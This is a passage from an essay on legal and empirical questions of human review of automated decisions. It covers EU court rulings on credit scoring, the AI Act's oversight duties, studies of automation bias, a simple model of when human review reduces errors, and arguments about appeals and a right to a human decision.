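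The word "solely" suggests that a company could easily avoid the rule by having a machine produce a score and letting somebody else sign the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case noted that she might never get an explanation, since SCHUFA hadn't made the decision and so wouldn't owe her one, and the lender didn't know how the score worked.

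The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22 by treating the score as only a preparatory step. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

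Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the ruling rests on a factual finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. How people use a score therefore matters more than who signs the refusal letter. But it is hard to say how often a reviewer must disagree with a machine to count as deciding. A reviewer who agrees 95% of the time may have read every file and found the machine usually right, or may have read none.

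In February 2025 the Court ruled in another case, about the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. This would be especially useful to somebody who suspects age discrimination, because it could show what would have happened if they had been 30 instead of 60.

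In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected on similar grounds, but its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed signs that national governments had dropped the change. The governments settled their negotiating position in October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so the existing article still applies.

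Britain has already loosened its limits on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a machine alone may make most decisions that significantly affect people, provided that they can find out about the decision, contest it and get human intervention. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data. The change supports people who doubt that such limits last, since the GDPR had applied for only seven years when Parliament passed the Act.

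Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, credit, public benefits and emergency triage. Cars fall under separate EU vehicle rules. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and must stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

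Article 14 was due to apply to most of these systems from August 2026. Negotiators agreed in May to set new fixed dates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* gives 29 June as the date the change was adopted. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

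### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

These laws work only if reviewers notice when a machine is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, makes them less likely to do so. It can lead people to follow a bad recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated the second kind of error in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. Some had an automatic aid that usually warned them about important events. When it failed to warn them, they missed about 41% of the events, even though the events appeared on their instruments. Students without the aid missed about 3%.

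Experts make such mistakes too. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms and showed them suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
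| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the grades right when the suggestion was wrong. Radiologists also often learn later whether a patient had cancer, whereas a benefits official who approves a wrongful refusal may never find out it was wrong.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed officers reviewing matches from live facial recognition software during the Metropolitan Police's trials in London. The software reported 42 possible matches with a watch list. Officers rejected 16 of them and tried to stop the other 26 people. Their review prevented some mistaken stops, but 14 of the 22 people they managed to check had been misidentified.

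In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't provide the oversight they call for. He doesn't conclude that machines should decide alone. He thinks oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems by making officials and the public feel safe enough to accept them, and by letting agencies blame the reviewer later. If he is right, human review could make a slippery slope worse by persuading people to take the first step without protecting them from what follows. Green would require agencies to show beforehand that an algorithm is suitable and that evidence supports their plan for overseeing it, and then to get public approval.

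Reviewers may also have too little time. According to Hindi (2025), Green has said that they often face tight schedules and many cases. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for an unemployment benefit ruling from three hours to five minutes. Software would draft the ruling from hearing transcripts and other evidence, and a human referee would review and sign it. In five minutes, a referee could check whether the draft makes sense but could hardly read the transcript and find out what the draft left out.

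Other reviewers have done better. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw some incorrect risk scores because of a technical fault. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The staff could compare the scores with other information they had about the families.

Reviewers can also depart from a machine's assessment because they care about something it doesn't measure. In Virginia, judges used a score that predicted whether an offender would commit another crime, and being young raised the score. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges were still lenient towards young defendants, probably because courts have long considered young people less blameworthy. Their leniency made the sentences less useful for preventing crime, but it also kept a prediction based on age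 from determining how long someone spent in prison.

Human discretion doesn't always reduce discrimination. Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a lenient bail recommendation for a moderate-risk defendant who was Black than for a similar defendant who was white.

### When review leads to fewer mistakes

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer overturns 30% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. That corrects 30 mistakes and leaves 70, but it also wrongly reverses 45 of the 900 right decisions. After the review, 115 decisions are wrong, 15 more than before.

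Let w be the share of decisions the machine gets wrong, c the share of wrong decisions the reviewer overturns, and f the share of right decisions the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if:

w × c > (1 − w) × f

In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The reviewer would have to catch more than 45% of the mistakes, or spoil fewer than about 3.3% of the right decisions. The more accurate the machine is, the more mistakes the reviewer has to catch:

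| Machine's error rate | Share of mistakes a reviewer must catch to break even, if f is 5% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 2% | Impossible |

Rare mistakes are probably also harder to notice. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Checking a file is a different task, but a reviewer who has just read 200 correct decisions may well pay less attention to the next one.

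Counting mistakes can mislead if some are worse than others. Suppose all 1,000 decisions are refusals, and wrongly refusing a disabled person is twice as bad as paying somebody who isn't entitled. The harm is 100 × 2 = 200 without review and 70 × 2 + 45 × 1 = 185 with it. Review is then worth having even though it increases the number of mistakes, as long as it doesn't cost too much.

The total also doesn't show who benefits from the reviewer's corrections. If the machine wrongly refuses 50 men and 50 women, and the reviewer overturns 40% of the men's refusals but only 20% of the women's, 30 men and 40 women are still wrongly refused. The overall catch rate is 30%, as before. In this case, the machine treated men and women equally, and the human review introduced a bias.

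### Designing better reviews

One way to reduce automation bias is to make people think before they see or accept the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people in 2021. Some participants had to make their own decision first, wait for the machine's suggestion or ask to see it. They followed bad suggestions less often than people who simply saw a suggestion with an explanation. But participants liked the more effective designs least, so an office that let its staff choose would probably end up with a less effective one.

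Organisations can also concentrate human effort where it does the most good. In a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, software scored mammograms for the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores. This approach found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 when two radiologists read every scan without AI, and it reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. The trial shows that doctors can do better with a machine than without one, but it didn't test whether the machine alone would have done better.

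Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone addressed that question in 2024 by combining the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with a machine did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the machine, but tended to do worse than the machine alone when the machine was better. Review is therefore most promising when the reviewer has information that the machine lacks, as in Allegheny County.

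An agency can find out whether its reviews work by adding test files with known answers to the queue. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of luggage. The agency could then estimate c and f, and check whether they differ between men and women or between old and young people. It shouldn't rely only on reviewers' impressions. For a similar reason, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), which is about drivers of partly automated cars, combines questionnaires with measurements of behaviour.

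Test files can't settle cases where the ethics is disputed. If doctors disagree about whether a younger patient should come first, nobody can put the right answer in a test file. An agency could still use them to measure whether reviewers apply its policy, but not whether the policy is fair.

### Blame and lost skill

The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury uses the term "moral outsourcing" to describe blaming technology, rather than the people who made or used it, for harm. A minister does this by saying that an algorithm stopped somebody's benefits when officials chose the algorithm and set its threshold. Requiring a named person to approve each decision makes this excuse harder to use.

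But human review can also put too much blame on the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone a "moral crumple zone" if they take the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Some of the blame was fair because she had neglected her job, but Uber had assigned her to watch a car drive itself for hours and step in within seconds when it failed.

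The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that people also need practice to keep their moral skills. A nurse learns to balance a frightened patient's wishes against his safety by doing it many times. If a machine takes over these judgements, new nurses may not learn to make them and experienced nurses may get worse at them. Vallor thinks technology can also improve moral skills, depending on how people design and use it.

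If moral skill does decline, that would be a good reason to fear a slippery slope. Each year of delegation would leave fewer people able to review the machine or take over from it, the kind of loss of control Walton has in mind. But most of the evidence is about other skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

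The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the drop. Detecting a growth is also very different from deciding who should be treated first. Nobody seems to have followed caseworkers or judges for long enough to show that delegation weakens their moral judgement. The judges in Virginia seem to have used the risk scores less over time, which is some evidence that dependence doesn't always grow.

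### Reasons, appeals and a right to a human decision

Someone refused by a machine may want reasons, an appeal, or a human decision from the start. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four possible justifications for a right to a human decision: human decisions might be more accurate, let people take part and receive reasons, or give each person individual consideration, and machine decisions might harm society more widely. He concludes that none of these justifies a general right.

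Two of his examples show why the question is difficult. A right to a human decision would have helped a woman in Arkansas but harmed families in Flint, Michigan. The woman was wrongly denied housing assistance because of an automated background check, and the mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. In Flint, the city dropped a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes after residents objected to it, and the people who took over found far fewer of them.

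Huq also thinks the line between human and machine decisions is less clear than it seems, because people design the machines. He thinks the real question is when people should be involved. This fits well with meaningful human control, which a designer may exercise long before a machine acts. Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. In the statistical sense, a forecast is well calibrated if, among people given a 70% chance of finding work, about 70% find it. Such a right would help protect people from careless software, but it wouldn't answer the main objection to Austria's job forecasts, which may well have been accurate.

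The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* concludes more broadly that people should insist on better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them, and suggests that the public may one day prefer machines. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the argument that machines must judge better than people because people judge so badly. They think decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates can easily miss. Shany (2023) observes that new human rights have historically needed broad political support as well as moral arguments, and Britain's recent change suggests that a right to a human decision doesn't yet have that support everywhere.

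A right to appeal is easier to justify, because it doesn't assume that people usually decide better. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes such a right, modelled on due process. Appeals can also make better use of reviewers' time, since people often know when a decision about them is wrong. Suppose 20% of the 100 wrongly refused claimants appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, which corrects 16 mistakes. If 2% of the 900 rightly refused claimants also appeal and one in ten of them wins, that adds about two mistakes. The total falls from 100 to about 86, whereas reviewing every case raised it to 115.

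In this example, which also uses invented figures, 80 people were wrongly refused and never appealed. Some might be too ill to fill in a form, and others might not know that the machine had made a mistake. Giving everyone reasons for the decision would help some of them, and reviewing a random sample of refusals would help find the others.

An appeal comes too late when a decision is both fast and irreversible, as when a driverless car kills a pedestrian. Such decisions need review before the machine is used, when an inspector can test whether its choices change with a person's age or sex. A right to a human decision is easier to defend for slower irreversible decisions, such as who gets a liver transplant, than for routine loans, as long as the doctor has the time and information to disagree with the machine.
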